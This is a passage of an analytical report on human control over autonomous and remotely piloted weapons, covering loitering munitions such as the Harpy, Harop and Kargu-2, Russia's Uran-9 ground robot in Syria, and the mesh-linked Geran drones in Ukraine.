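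Sources also disagree about where the SGR-A1 served. SIPRI says that South Korea never fielded it in the demilitarised zone, because the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons there, and that the army tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq. But SIPRI also cites a 2010 Stars and Stripes article headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". SIPRI appears to infer the gun's absence from the armistice terms, but South Korea could have deployed it in breach of them.

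### A radar hunter and its successor

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, which attacks on its own, and built a different weapon to bring an operator into the attack. The Harpy grew out of the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces used decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles to suppress air defences. Before launch, the crew define an area and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy launches from a canister on a truck, flies to the area by itself and circles for up to nine hours while its seeker searches for those frequencies. If it detects a match, it dives on the source without anyone's approval.

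IAI advertises the Harpy as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon", according to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023). The company also advertises an automatic abort function, which makes the Harpy break off its attack and go back to circling if the enemy switches off the radar. In the basic design, therefore, the enemy's radar crew can stop an attack more easily than the people who launched it. IAI later developed a data link for the Harpy so that operators could designate targets from a distance.

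The Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, has ordinary and infrared cameras and a two-way link. It flies to a holding area by itself, but an operator then directs it to the target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. SIPRI reports that operators of such weapons can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, then make the munition destroy itself, send it back to circling or, in some cases, bring it home.

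The link and cameras made the weapon more useful as well as easier to control. A working radar can be detected by its signal, but a parked truck emits no such signal, so a person or a machine has to recognise it. With an operator watching the video, the Harop could attack vehicles and other targets that a Harpy could not detect.

A link to an operator also addresses an objection that helped end several foreign programmes. Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing loitering munitions that would attack autonomously, but cancelled them before they entered service. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI names the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

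Sources disagree about whether the Harop can still attack alone. SIPRI reports that it has a mode that needs an operator and a fully autonomous mode, which users seem to reserve for attacks on air defences. Watts and Bode quote analysts who say it homes in on radars by itself, but their own list of its sensors includes only cameras. IAI describes it as having a human in the loop. In their longer study, Bode and Watts suggest that it may be technically able to strike without human assessment, but its users currently keep an operator in the loop.

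In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop to hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including artillery, air defences and a bus carrying volunteers. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said the attack on the bus killed seven people. SIPRI, citing the website Azeri Defense, reports that Azerbaijani forces used the mode that requires an operator, which would mean that someone watched the bus on a screen and allowed the attack.

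In the 2020 war, Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys and flew them towards Armenian air defences. According to the analyst Joël Postma, the Harops detected signals from the radars tracking the biplanes and dived on the radars, much as a Harpy would. Video from that October appears to show a Harop destroying a radar that served an S-300 air defence battery. The footage would look the same whether or not an operator had approved the strike.

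IAI has since combined the two methods in its Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, which has a radar seeker and cameras. It can reportedly attack a radar by itself, or the seeker can point the cameras at a suspected target so that an operator can inspect it and approve the attack.

### Approval as a matter of procedure

The American company Anduril connects its Altius 600 and 700 drones through Lattice, its AI software. According to Noah Tan in Just Security, the drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate as a swarm that hunts and attacks. Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator", and describes the Altius operator as "on the loop". That would make the Altius an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

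In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must decide whether to attack or abort. By his account, crews use it as a semi-autonomous weapon system.

The two descriptions are compatible because the first covers what the drone can do and the second covers how people use it. But both come from Anduril, and neither specifies what enforces the approval step. If the software blocks attacks without approval, engineers would have to alter it before the drone could attack alone. A commander could waive the requirement with an order if it appears only in the operating manual. Tan attributes the restraint to both the system's design and standard procedure, so it is unclear how much depends on each.

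AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, another American loitering munition, is less autonomous. Tan writes that operators largely piloted the earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive. Terminal guidance could then pursue the chosen target even if the control link failed, as it now can on some small Ukrainian drones. AeroVironment similarly advertises that once the user designates a target, munitions in the Switchblade family keep following it if it moves. Because a person has selected the target, the Switchblade remains semi-autonomous even when nobody can call it back.

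Bode and Watts nevertheless list the Switchblade 600 among the munitions that apparently have software to recognise targets or objects. In a June 2023 post for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, they also quote AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, who said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Nawabi was describing what the company could build, so his remark is not evidence that the munitions it had already delivered could select their own targets. The public evidence of an unused ability to select targets is therefore stronger for the Altius than for the Switchblade 600.

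### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that someone let such a weapon attack on its own concerns the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. It has a range of ten kilometres and a flight time of half an hour. Turkey was supporting Libya's Government of National Accord in a civil war against General Khalifa Haftar's forces, some of which were retreating in March 2020.

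A UN Panel of Experts described what followed in one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages, dated March 2021. It wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of such a system and also mentioned other loitering munitions. The panel said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The paragraph attracted worldwide attention that May, and many journalists presented the episode as the first time a loitering munition had attacked soldiers autonomously.

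The panel's wording supports a weaker claim. The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone hit which convoy, and "remotely engaged" could mean that people controlled some of the attacks. Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not say whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode, or state outright that its strikes hurt anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties" only for the battle as a whole.

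A munition that needs no link after launch may just be flying to coordinates its user entered, without selecting a target itself. A 2018 STM video advertised that the Kargu could "fire-and-forget" once its user had entered the target's coordinates. The word "find" is the best support for the autonomous reading, because it implies that the drone searches for its own targets. But the paragraph does not describe any particular search or strike.

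STM denied the claim. Hakan Güleryüz, then its chief executive, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. A spokesperson called the panel's information "speculative, unverified". But Bode and Watts document that the company had described the drone differently before the controversy.

| | STM's earlier description | STM's later description |
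|---|---|---|
| Product name | "Autonomous rotary wing attack drone" | "Rotary wing attack drone loitering munition system" |
| Who carries out a strike | The drone has "both autonomous and manual modes" | The operator performs the whole strike |
| Use of autonomy | Image processing and "deep learning algorithms"; a video shows the drone detecting and hitting a parked pick-up truck | Navigation only, though STM still advertises automatic target recognition |

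Bode and Watts think the language probably changed while the drone stayed the same. The timing supports them, but it does not show which description was accurate. STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy while it was looking for buyers and to play it down once newspapers were calling it a killer robot. In his denial, Güleryüz also said that the company's AI could tell people, animals and vehicles apart. That goes beyond navigation, but software can do it and still leave the choice of target to an operator.

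In a July 2026 article, Tan still treats the matter as a dispute between STM and outside analysts. The public evidence shows that the Kargu-2 may have been able to attack without an operator and that the panel believed someone had programmed it to do so, but not that a particular Kargu-2 chose a particular victim. Inspectors would probably need the drone's software or logs to establish that.

### A survey of 24 munitions

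Bode and Watts's 2023 study is the broadest search among these sources for similar functions in other loitering munitions. They selected 24 models from ten countries, including products from established Israeli and American manufacturers, newer designs from countries such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had seen combat. For each model, they recorded what it could attack, what it did by itself and what its operator was supposed to do. They relied first on manufacturers' brochures and defence ministries' statements, then on news reports, earlier catalogues and social media. Chinese and Russian speakers helped with material in those languages. Bode and Watts also examined the fighting in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

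All 24 munitions appeared to have some automatic navigation, and a majority reportedly let the operator abort an attack. At least eight apparently had target- or object-recognition software. In their blog post, Bode and Watts count 14 munitions whose intended targets include people and 18 that manufacturers advertise for use in populated areas. Recognizing targets in populated areas is much harder than searching for radar signals, as the Harpy does, because these areas are more likely to contain objects that the software's designers never tested it on.

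Their argument that human control may be nominal depends on the conditions in which an operator approves an attack. The operator may have only moments to judge a target that the software has already marked, and may know too little about the surroundings to doubt the software's choice. In the Patriot shootdowns, crews approved targets they should have questioned. Controlling several weapons at once can leave even less time for each decision. The Polish company WB Group says that one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If all ten needed a decision within the same minute, the operator would have an average of six seconds for each.

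Watts and Bode call their catalogue entries "indicative rather than definite" because they did not use the weapons, see them tested or know the rules of engagement. Relying on manufacturers is a particular weakness, as the Kargu-2's changing description shows. They quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who notes that companies talk up autonomous features that often only help a drone manoeuvre and hit a target a person has identified.

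The sample also cannot show how common latent capabilities are among the weapons that armies own. It includes munitions that never entered service, such as Britain's Fire Shadow, and leaves out Iranian designs. Bode and Watts write that the munitions they examined "appear to have a latent capability" to select and strike targets without further intervention. Their count does not fully support this, since only eight of the 24 had recognition software, and such software does not necessarily select a target. SIPRI's 2017 survey found four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets alone, all of them Israeli. SIPRI's four and Bode and Watts's eight measure different things, so they do not show that the number doubled in six years.

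Bode and Watts wrote in June 2023 that armies did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapon systems. Ukrainian intelligence has since described a Russian munition, the V2U, that may be an exception. Bode and Watts were more concerned about where design was heading and what armies might do with existing functions.

### Whether a latent capability stays off

In their blog post, Bode and Watts warn that an army whose weapons can fire without an operator may eventually use them that way to gain an advantage, since no binding international rules deal specifically with autonomy in weapons. Outsiders might not notice, because a sentry gun looks the same in every mode and a munition leaves much the same wreckage whether a person or the weapon chose the target. Removing the operator takes more work for some weapons than for others.

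| Weapon | What keeps an operator in the attack | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II | A password and a firing command | The operating mode, or the safety features if the customer's version restricts it |
| Harop | The operator picks the target on video | The operating mode, if SIPRI is right that it has an autonomous one |
| Altius | An approval step in design and procedure | An order, the software or both |
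| Switchblade 600 | The operator selects the target before the dive | Software that can select targets |
| Kargu-2 | A button press, according to STM | Perhaps only the operating mode, if STM's early advertising was accurate |

Where a setting or an order is enough to let a weapon fire without an operator's approval, an army could make the change during a war without buying anything. Jamming would give it a strong motive, because an operator cannot approve a target over a broken link. Analysts cited by Bode and Watts suggested in early 2023 that the war in Ukraine could prompt the software changes that existing munitions would need.

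Tan replies that policy and procedure are real restraints, because armies have their own reasons not to let a weapon act alone. An autonomous weapon may react badly to surroundings its designers did not anticipate or attack the wrong target, and an enemy may hack it. The Super aEgis II's customers asked for an operator although no treaty required one, which supports his argument. An army whose soldiers walk past a gun every day has an obvious interest in stopping it from firing at them.

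Tan's evidence from American policy is less firm. He reads the Pentagon's directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and he knows of no reports to the contrary. He acknowledges that the Pentagon has never said so directly, and the directive does not ban such weapons.

The US Army's instruction not to use Patriot's automatic mode held for about seven years, until Iraqi Scud missiles made automatic fire seem the smaller risk.

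Better technology could weaken such restraints even if no new threat arises. Tan concedes that policies requiring an operator often reflect the weapons' remaining technical limits. DoDAAM's customers wanted safeguards because they thought the gun might make a mistake, and they would have less reason to keep the password if its software could reliably recognise people.

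## Russia's Uran-9 ground robot: failed remote control in Syria

The Uran-9 is an uncrewed Russian ground vehicle that looks like a small tank and carries a cannon and missiles. Its sellers advertised an autonomous mode, but in Syria its operators depended on a radio link and repeatedly lost control of it. Once they lost contact, the vehicle could do little by itself, unlike DoDAAM's gun, which could fire alone and which customers had wanted a person to restrain.

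### The vehicle and its advertised autonomy

The Russian manufacturer JSC 766 UPTK unveiled the Uran-9 at an arms fair near Moscow in September 2016. It runs on tracks, weighs 10 to 12 tonnes and is about five metres long. Army Technology's *Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle* lists a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, four anti-tank missiles with a range of up to 6 km, and six short-range rockets for use against soldiers in shelters. A full set consists of four vehicles, a command truck and a transporter. An operator drives a vehicle and fires its weapons from the truck, up to 3 km away, or from a portable control panel.

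In the advertised autonomous mode, the vehicle follows a path that the operator has set, steers round obstacles, and detects, identifies and tracks targets. Army Technology adds that it can "defend enemy targets" in this mode, a garbled phrase that may mean it attacks them. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*, from January 2019, says the vehicle has only limited autonomy if it loses its signal, mainly for getting round obstacles on a pre-programmed path. It cites only unnamed sources for the claim that the Uran-9 might also engage an enemy without human direction.

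The better evidence is against that last claim, which, if true, would make the Uran-9 an autonomous weapon system. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military robots, wrote in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) that the vehicles "must be operated remotely" and that designers were still developing the electronics to make them more autonomous. Two Russian specialists, P. A. Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin, discussed the Uran-9 and similar robots in a military journal in 2019. According to *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, they wrote that only a person using remote control was trusted with the decision to open fire.

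If that was still true in 2019, the vehicles sent to Syria earlier probably had no more autonomy. They were remotely piloted weapons, perhaps with some ability to follow a route, and no published account of the trial describes anyone using the autonomous mode.

### What Anisimov reported

Andrei P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at the Russian defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, made the results public at a conference held at the naval academy in St Petersburg from 3 to 6 April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* gives the fullest account of his findings, and Bendett's summary agrees with it on every important figure. The results fell far short of Army Technology's specifications.

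| | Advertised | Reported from Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Control range | Up to 3 km | 300 to 500 m on average, among low-rise buildings |
| Target detection | 6 km by day, 3 km by night | No more than 2 km |
| 30 mm cannon | Stabilised | Not stabilised, so the vehicle had to stop to fire; six delays and one complete failure |

Operators also lost control of the vehicles 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. An optical station meant to spot enemy sights and observation devices failed to detect them and often produced false signals. The rollers and suspension springs repeatedly needed repair in the field. Anisimov concluded that the Uran-9 could not perform its assigned tasks.

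Some of these faults, such as the trouble with the springs, had nothing to do with remote control and would also have affected a crewed vehicle. It is less clear whether remote control caused the cannon's problems. Defence Blog describes the gun itself as unstable, whereas The National Interest says that the operators' commands to fire arrived late six times and once did not get through, which, if true, would be further failures of control. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, quotes a BAE Systems review that also mentions delayed fire commands, but the review's wording is so close to The National Interest's that it is probably not independent evidence.

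Reports also disagree about how far away the operators could be. The two accounts closest to Anisimov's talk give 300 to 500 metres, and The National Interest gives 300 to 400. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) gives only 33 to 54 metres, and puts the vehicle among high-rise buildings. It cites no source, and the low figure looks like an arithmetical error, because 300 to 500 metres is 328 to 547 yards, almost exactly ten times Army Recognition's numbers. The article also gives the advertised range as 2.9 km, which is what 3 km becomes when rounded to 1.8 miles and converted back. The 300 to 500 metre figure is much more credible.

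The date of the trial is less certain. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) says that Russia sent two vehicles in 2016, while Army Recognition says they went in May 2017. Defence Blog and Bendett report no date from Anisimov's talk, so it shows only that the tests he described took place before April 2018. A separate Army Recognition data sheet, *Uran-9 UGV*, says the manufacturer finished its demonstrator in early September 2016. Deployment that year would have been very quick, so 2017 is more likely. The weapon was unfinished on either date, since AFPC, an American foreign policy institute, reports that a Russian general said in March 2018 that official tests would end later that year.

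Some observers doubted that the trial had happened at all. In May 2018 the defence ministry said that the Uran-9 had proved itself in Syria, but it had published no footage of the vehicle there. It had, however, publicised a mine-clearing robot, the Uran-6. Hollings wrote in *Russia claims its unmanned drone-tank has seen combat in Syria* that one blurry picture of the supposed Uran-9 was widely thought to show an old Syrian tank. Anisimov's findings make the trial much more credible, since a researcher employed by the ministry had no obvious reason to invent failures. Bendett nonetheless qualified the findings with "if true", and most later articles add little support because they repeat the same talk.

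In September 2018 an industry source told the defence publisher Jane's that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance" in Syria. C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) reports this and adds that, according to the source, engineers were trying to improve the robot's range, response time and data bandwidth. One would expect those improvements after the failures Anisimov described, so the source indirectly confirmed his account.

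### Why a ground robot needs its link so badly

Radio signals carrying live video travel best when nothing stands between the two antennas. An aircraft high above a town usually has a clear path to its ground station, but the Uran-9 is only two and a half metres tall, so a house or a low hill can cut it off from the command truck. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), a study for an Estonian defence institute, explains that buildings interfere with signals and make them drop out. This problem was hard to foresee from earlier test footage, which, as Bendett noticed, showed the Uran-9 in a large open field.

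The link also has to carry pictures from several cameras to the operator, and steering and firing commands back to the robot. StrategyPage blames the failure in Syria mainly on too little bandwidth for the sensors, driving and weapons together, while The National Interest blames terrain. Both may be right, since a signal weakened by walls can carry less data. None of the accounts of Anisimov's talk attributes the losses of control to enemy jamming, which has cut the links of many small drones in Ukraine.

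Driving is also harder to automate than flying. An aircraft that loses its link can often circle or fly home without meeting obstacles. A ground vehicle has to find a surface that will bear its weight, and a camera may not show whether tall grass hides a ditch or whether a heap of rubble will collapse under twelve tonnes. Streets also change during a battle, so a route that was clear when the operator programmed it may have a burnt-out car or a fleeing family on it an hour later.

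These difficulties left the Uran-9 with no safe way to act when it lost its link. If it stopped, it would sit in the open with its missiles on board, and an hour and a half is long enough for an enemy to walk up and destroy or capture it. If it kept driving at its top cross-country speed of 25 km/h, it would cover more than 400 metres in a minute, roughly the maximum distance at which operators could control it. Turning back would also require it to see obstacles. Fighting on alone would mean choosing targets with sensors that produced false signals, and Anisimov listed telling friend from foe among the unsolved problems of such machines. Neither Defence Blog nor Bendett reports what the vehicles did during the 19 losses of control.

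Moving the command truck closer to the Uran-9 restores the link but removes much of the protection that remote control is meant to give the operators, because at 300 metres the truck is within range of ordinary machine guns. Short-range control works better for the Uran-6, which Russian forces used to clear mines in Palmyra, because its operators do not need to find and shoot an enemy who is returning fire.

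By Bendett's account, Anisimov thought uncrewed ground systems would be unable to take an effective part in combat for another 10 to 15 years, until 2028 at the earliest. He also warned that a distant operator may struggle to understand what is happening around the vehicle, a problem that a perfect radio would only partly solve. In the meantime, he recommended using such robots once, against fixed and well-defended positions, with repair crews nearby and other troops alongside. He thought they should never go in alone, because a breakdown would then endanger the mission.

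### What Russia changed

Russia kept the Uran-9 and looked for less demanding uses for it. In the large Vostok exercise of 2018, according to The National Interest, the vehicles covered engineers and Uran-6 robots clearing obstacles. Engineers also increased the number of Shmel rockets on the Uran-9 from six to twelve, which added firepower but did not improve the control link.

For the Zapad exercise in 2021, the army planned to use the vehicles to guard warehouses, communication centres and command posts behind the front. Douro's *Dull, Dirty, Not Necessarily Dangerous* cites a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestiya that the robots would detect intruders and small drones and either attack them or pass their coordinates to other units. Guard duty suits a machine with a poor control link because the vehicle can stay in one place, near its operators, on ground they have had time to check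 for blind spots.

The Uran-9's formal status remained unclear for years. News outlets reported in January 2019 that the army had adopted it, but Fediushko, in *Russia to export armed ground robots*, found no official confirmation that summer. Army Recognition's data sheet dates its service from 2021. In October of that year, however, General Oleg Salyukov, commander of the ground forces, said that the army would accept it during 2022 and run large trials to decide how many to buy, Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for Janes. Salyukov's statement is the best evidence, and it suggests that more than three years after Anisimov's talk, the army still had not settled what the vehicle was for. The ground forces had also announced an experimental unit with 20 Uran-9s, some upgraded, but Shephard Media's *Russia promotes Uran* found the doctrine for using them unclear.

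Russian engineers were meanwhile working on the control link and on making robots less dependent on it. Allik and colleagues describe three options. The first is a cable, which carries the signal past walls but can snag. The second is a drone that relays the radio signal from overhead. Russia was reportedly developing this method, which works best where the enemy cannot easily shoot drones down. The third is a robot that needs no operator, which Allik and colleagues thought Russian technology was unlikely to achieve in the near future.

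Some Russian specialists wanted ground robots to be more autonomous. According to a 2019 article in the journal *Military Thought*, cited by Thomas, autonomous ground robots would resist jamming better, and only their power supply would limit their range. That same year, experts at Anisimov's institute recommended giving military robots systems that could make decisions about movement and the use of equipment, "including weapons". Thomas takes this as a sign that the ministry supported letting robots use weapons independently. However, the recommendation does not show that anyone had built such a robot.

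The projects under way were more cautious. Marker, an experimental vehicle that Russia's Advanced Research Foundation showed on video in 2019, was meant to plan its own route and choose which of its weapons to use, while an operator designated the target. This would make it a semi-autonomous weapon system. A control system called Unikum could reportedly position ten robots and search for targets, but it also left the attack to an operator. Both systems would reduce the steering commands sent over the link, but an operator would still need a connection to approve each new target.

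Allik and colleagues feared that Russia would eventually drop that requirement as well. They pointed to poor links in cities, the army's wish to fight faster than soldiers can react, and its disregard for civilian casualties. The Uran-9's record supports the point about poor links, because it shows how strong the practical case for autonomy becomes when remote control fails. It also shows why autonomy would be dangerous, since the robot would have had to choose targets using the same sensors that performed badly for a human operator.

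### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, Edmonds and Bendett predicted in *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict* that Russia would use many of the uncrewed systems it had tried out in Syria. The Uran-9 appears to have been an exception. Citing Defence Blog, Kohanets reports in the Ukrainian government-backed outlet United24 Media that there has been no verified combat use of the robot since the invasion began. Russian units have instead built ground robots in workshops and used them for a few specialised jobs. A Ukrainian outlet has an interest in mocking Russian weapons, but a robot weighing about 12 tonnes would be hard to hide on a front that drones film all day.

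Ukraine has gone further in organising such machines. According to Kohanets, its 3rd Assault Brigade has set up a unit of ground robots that can carry out strikes. Kohanets does not describe how either army's soldiers control their robots, so the Uran-9's absence is some evidence of how useful it is, but doesn't show whether the machines that took its place can drive or choose targets by themselves.

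Cost may explain part of the preference for improvised robots. Bendett told Janes in 2021 that the Russian ministry was discussing whether to treat the Uran-9 as expendable, and that it would have to find a role in which losing such an expensive vehicle did not hurt the budget. A failed link is easier to accept with a small workshop-built robot, because a unit that cannot reach the stranded robot loses a cheap machine rather than an expensive vehicle armed with a cannon and missiles.

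## Russia's Geran and V2U drones: control links added after fielding

The Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2, had no radio link when it reached Ukraine in 2022. Russian engineers then added several kinds, eventually allowing an operator to watch the drone's video and steer it into a moving vehicle. Russia seems to have removed the link from a smaller drone, the V2U, for a time. Ukrainian specialists found no radio in examples from the autumn of 2025 and concluded that the drones were choosing their own targets, but one found in February 2026 had a modem. Most of what outsiders know about both weapons comes from Ukrainians who take apart recovered drones.

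### A weapon that flew alone but chose nothing

Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one near Kupiansk on 13 September. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a propeller-driven aircraft 3.5 metres long with a 54-kilogram warhead. The drone used satellite signals to follow a route its crew had entered before launch. When those signals failed, a unit that sensed the drone's movement kept it from straying too far. The drone could not send information back, so its crew had to find out by other means whether it had hit anything.

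The original Geran was a pre-programmed weapon, although news reports often call the Geran a loitering munition. It did not wait over an area or search for anything. *Networking the Shahed*, from the newsletter luftlage, also objects to the label, on the grounds that loitering munitions carry a camera and a two-way link, which the original lacked. That definition is rather narrow, since it would exclude Israel's radar-hunting Harpy.

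The Geran was autonomous only in its navigation. A person had already chosen the target, and the drone dived on those coordinates whatever was there. If soldiers had driven a fuel truck away an hour earlier, the drone would still hit the same spot, even if a family had since parked there.

The Geran had a long range because it flew without a control link. An operator using direct radio usually loses control of a drone after some tens of kilometres, while a drone that needs no operator can fly hundreds or even thousands. Without a link, however, the Geran could attack only stationary targets, such as power stations and warehouses.

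Ukraine's main electronic defence was to jam the satellite signals or send false ones. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that this neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. Such interference can make a drone hit a building that neither a person nor a computer selected, but it does not transfer the choice of target to the machine.

### Links that only reported back

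In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile-phone modem taped to its outside. Analysts thought the modem sent the drone's position over a Ukrainian phone network. If the reports stopped before the drone reached its target, planners in Russia could guess that air defences had shot it down at the last reported position and route later drones around that place. Used this way, the modem did not change how the drone carrying it flew. Some months later another Geran reportedly had a modem paired with a video camera.

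According to CSIS, this improvisation became standard equipment. In early 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a regular device that used both Russian and Ukrainian SIM cards, and by June almost every Geran carried the device.

The unit's capabilities are less clear. Ukrainian specialists believe it also helps a drone work out its position from phone masts when jamming blocks satellite signals. Leaked documents from Alabuga, the Russian industrial zone that houses one of the two Geran factories, suggest that by 2024 engineers were exploring how to send still pictures. But luftlage found no evidence that operators had managed sustained real-time control over mobile networks, which would need a fast and stable connection throughout the flight. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat believes Russia has tried more than once to control drones this way, though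 he thought it hard to judge how well it worked.

By mid-2025 the typical Geran had a connection that could loosely be called a control link, but it was still a pre-programmed weapon. A modem in the wreckage is therefore poor evidence that anyone piloted the drone.

### How drones pass a signal along

Real-time control came with mesh radios, which relay each other's signals. Over long distances, hills and the curve of the earth block a direct radio link. An operator's command instead goes from a ground station near the front or the border to the nearest drone, then from drone to drone farther into Ukraine until it reaches the attacking drone. Video travels back along the chain. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, quotes Michael Bohnert, a researcher at the RAND think tank, who compares the system to a bucket brigade with three or four lines of people side by side, who can pass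 buckets across as well as forward.

The network is hard to break because the radios send data through neighbouring drones if one falls. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist and government adviser known as Flash, said the survivors could still pass information after 80 per cent of the drones had gone. That cannot be true of every network, since the remaining drones must still be within range of one another. CSIS thinks Russia spread the radios so quickly because the network needs many drones carrying them. Some Gerans now fly in circles only to act as relays.

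Height also helps maintain the control link, because aircraft fly above the kind of obstacles that cut off the Uran-9. The same modems work much worse on the ground, according to the military commentator Vlad Shlepchenko in www1.ru's Russian account, *Mesh Network Vulnerability for "Geran" Drones Revealed After Starlink Shutdown* (2026).

Russia first tried the method on the Gerbera, a cheap foam drone used as a decoy and scout. Although luftlage dates this to 2025, *China's drone modem pipeline* (Zayakin and Ryan X, 2026) points out that Ukrainian military intelligence had already reported Chinese mesh modems in Gerberas in 2024, so 2024 is the better date.

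The Shahed followed in the summer of 2025. In June, Beskrestnov published photographs of a downed one with live video, radio control and a computer for analysing images. *Russia Uses Shahed Drones With Live Video Guidance at 150 km Range*, an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, called it the first such find. The drone may not have been a Geran, since a Telegram channel that studied the photographs thought Iran had built all of it. Debris from the following months is clearer evidence that Gerans carried control links, and CSIS reports that every series of Geran was using the network by early 2026. With a camera and a link, a Geran could wait over an area, look around and change targets on an operator's order. It was now remotely piloted for at least part of its flight, a large enough change to raise the question of whether it needed a new legal review.

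### Why delay spoils the aim

The video delay can grow with the drone's distance and the number of radios relaying the signal, according to a study by the Kyiv think tank KI Insights, summarised in dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*. The operator sees the scene slightly late, and the steering command then takes time to reach the drone.

The Geran-2 has a top speed of about 150 miles per hour, or 67 metres per second. At that speed, if the picture takes half a second to arrive and the command takes another half-second to return, the drone flies about 67 metres between capturing the scene and beginning to turn, even if the operator reacts immediately. A car travelling at 60 km/h moves 17 metres in that second. The jet-powered Geran-4, which CSIS says can reach 311 miles per hour, would fly about 139 metres.

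Delay matters little against a fuel depot, because the depot is still where the old picture shows it. A train is harder to hit, but it stays on its rails at a fairly steady speed, so an operator can aim ahead of it. Aiming ahead is less reliable against a road vehicle, because the driver can brake or turn off the road. This probably explains why Euromaidan Press described the delay as acceptable for attacking trains, while KI Insights considered the system poorly suited to precise manual aiming at fast targets.

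Russian engineers have also shortened the part of the attack that depends on the link. Aris (2026) reports in *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* that the operator of a variant known as the Geran Seeker picks out a target, such as a locomotive, from about a kilometre away, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. That last kilometre takes 15 seconds at the Geran-2's top speed. Because the on-board computer does not have to wait for a radio signal, a small jammer beside the railway can no longer interrupt the attack. Small drones near the front also use this technique, called terminal guidance.

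Neither report shows a Geran selecting a target by itself, though the terms "machine vision" and "AI" can suggest that it does. Keeping a camera on an object that a person has marked is much simpler than finding a target, and the software may not need to know what the object is. The Telegram channel that examined the June 2025 wreck likewise thought the drone's computer was meant to home in on a target at the end of the flight. If that is right, both drones are semi-autonomous weapon systems during the final approach.

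### Strikes on vehicles, ships and trains

On 2 December 2025 Beskrestnov released footage of a drone flying into a vehicle in the Chernihiv region. The vehicle belonged to a Ukrainian mobile fire team, a crew that drives around shooting down drones, and everyone survived. UNITED24 Media's *Guided Shahed Makes Its First Kill Attempt* calls it the first strike of this kind on an air defence unit and says the drone appears to have been under live control. A Telegram channel linked to Ukraine's General Staff identified the drone as "Geran-2 (or BM-35)". The BM-35 is a different Russian drone, so the footage is good evidence of remote piloting but weaker evidence that the drone being piloted was a Geran.

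luftlage lists several more attacks that month. On 12 December a Geran-2 that had been waiting over the Odesa area hit the Turkish cargo ship *Cenk T*, about 70 kilometres from Russian-occupied territory. On the night of 22 December another reportedly hit a moving train near Korosten, some 80 kilometres from Belarus. A Russian Telegram channel then published undated video, apparently from Gerans' cameras, of attacks on energy sites in the Chernihiv region. Two of those sites were about 140 kilometres from the nearest Russian or Belarusian border.

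The link also let Russia experiment with arming the Geran against aircraft. In December, Ukrainian forces intercepted one carrying an air-to-air missile, probably meant for the helicopters and planes that hunt such drones. The missile would have been of little use on a pre-programmed drone, because nobody could have seen an aircraft approaching or decided when to fire. According to luftlage, it is uncertain whether the combination worked.

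### Starlink and the contest over Kyiv

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, offered Russia a simpler link. Ukrainian media reported a Geran carrying a Starlink terminal in September 2024, but CSIS treats this as an experiment and says terminals never became standard equipment. Defence24's *The transformation of the “Geran-2” strike drones into a network-centred combat system* calls Starlink the biggest improvement to Russian drones in 2026, because it gave operators clear video at practically any distance. Both accounts could be true if terminals were common on smaller drones and only some Gerans carried them. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that Russia used terminals at scale on tactical and long-range drones but gave no figure for Gerans.

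SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The Institute soon saw that Russia was less able to hit Ukrainian supplies far behind the front. A private foreign company had removed operators' control over drones in flight by changing who could use its service.

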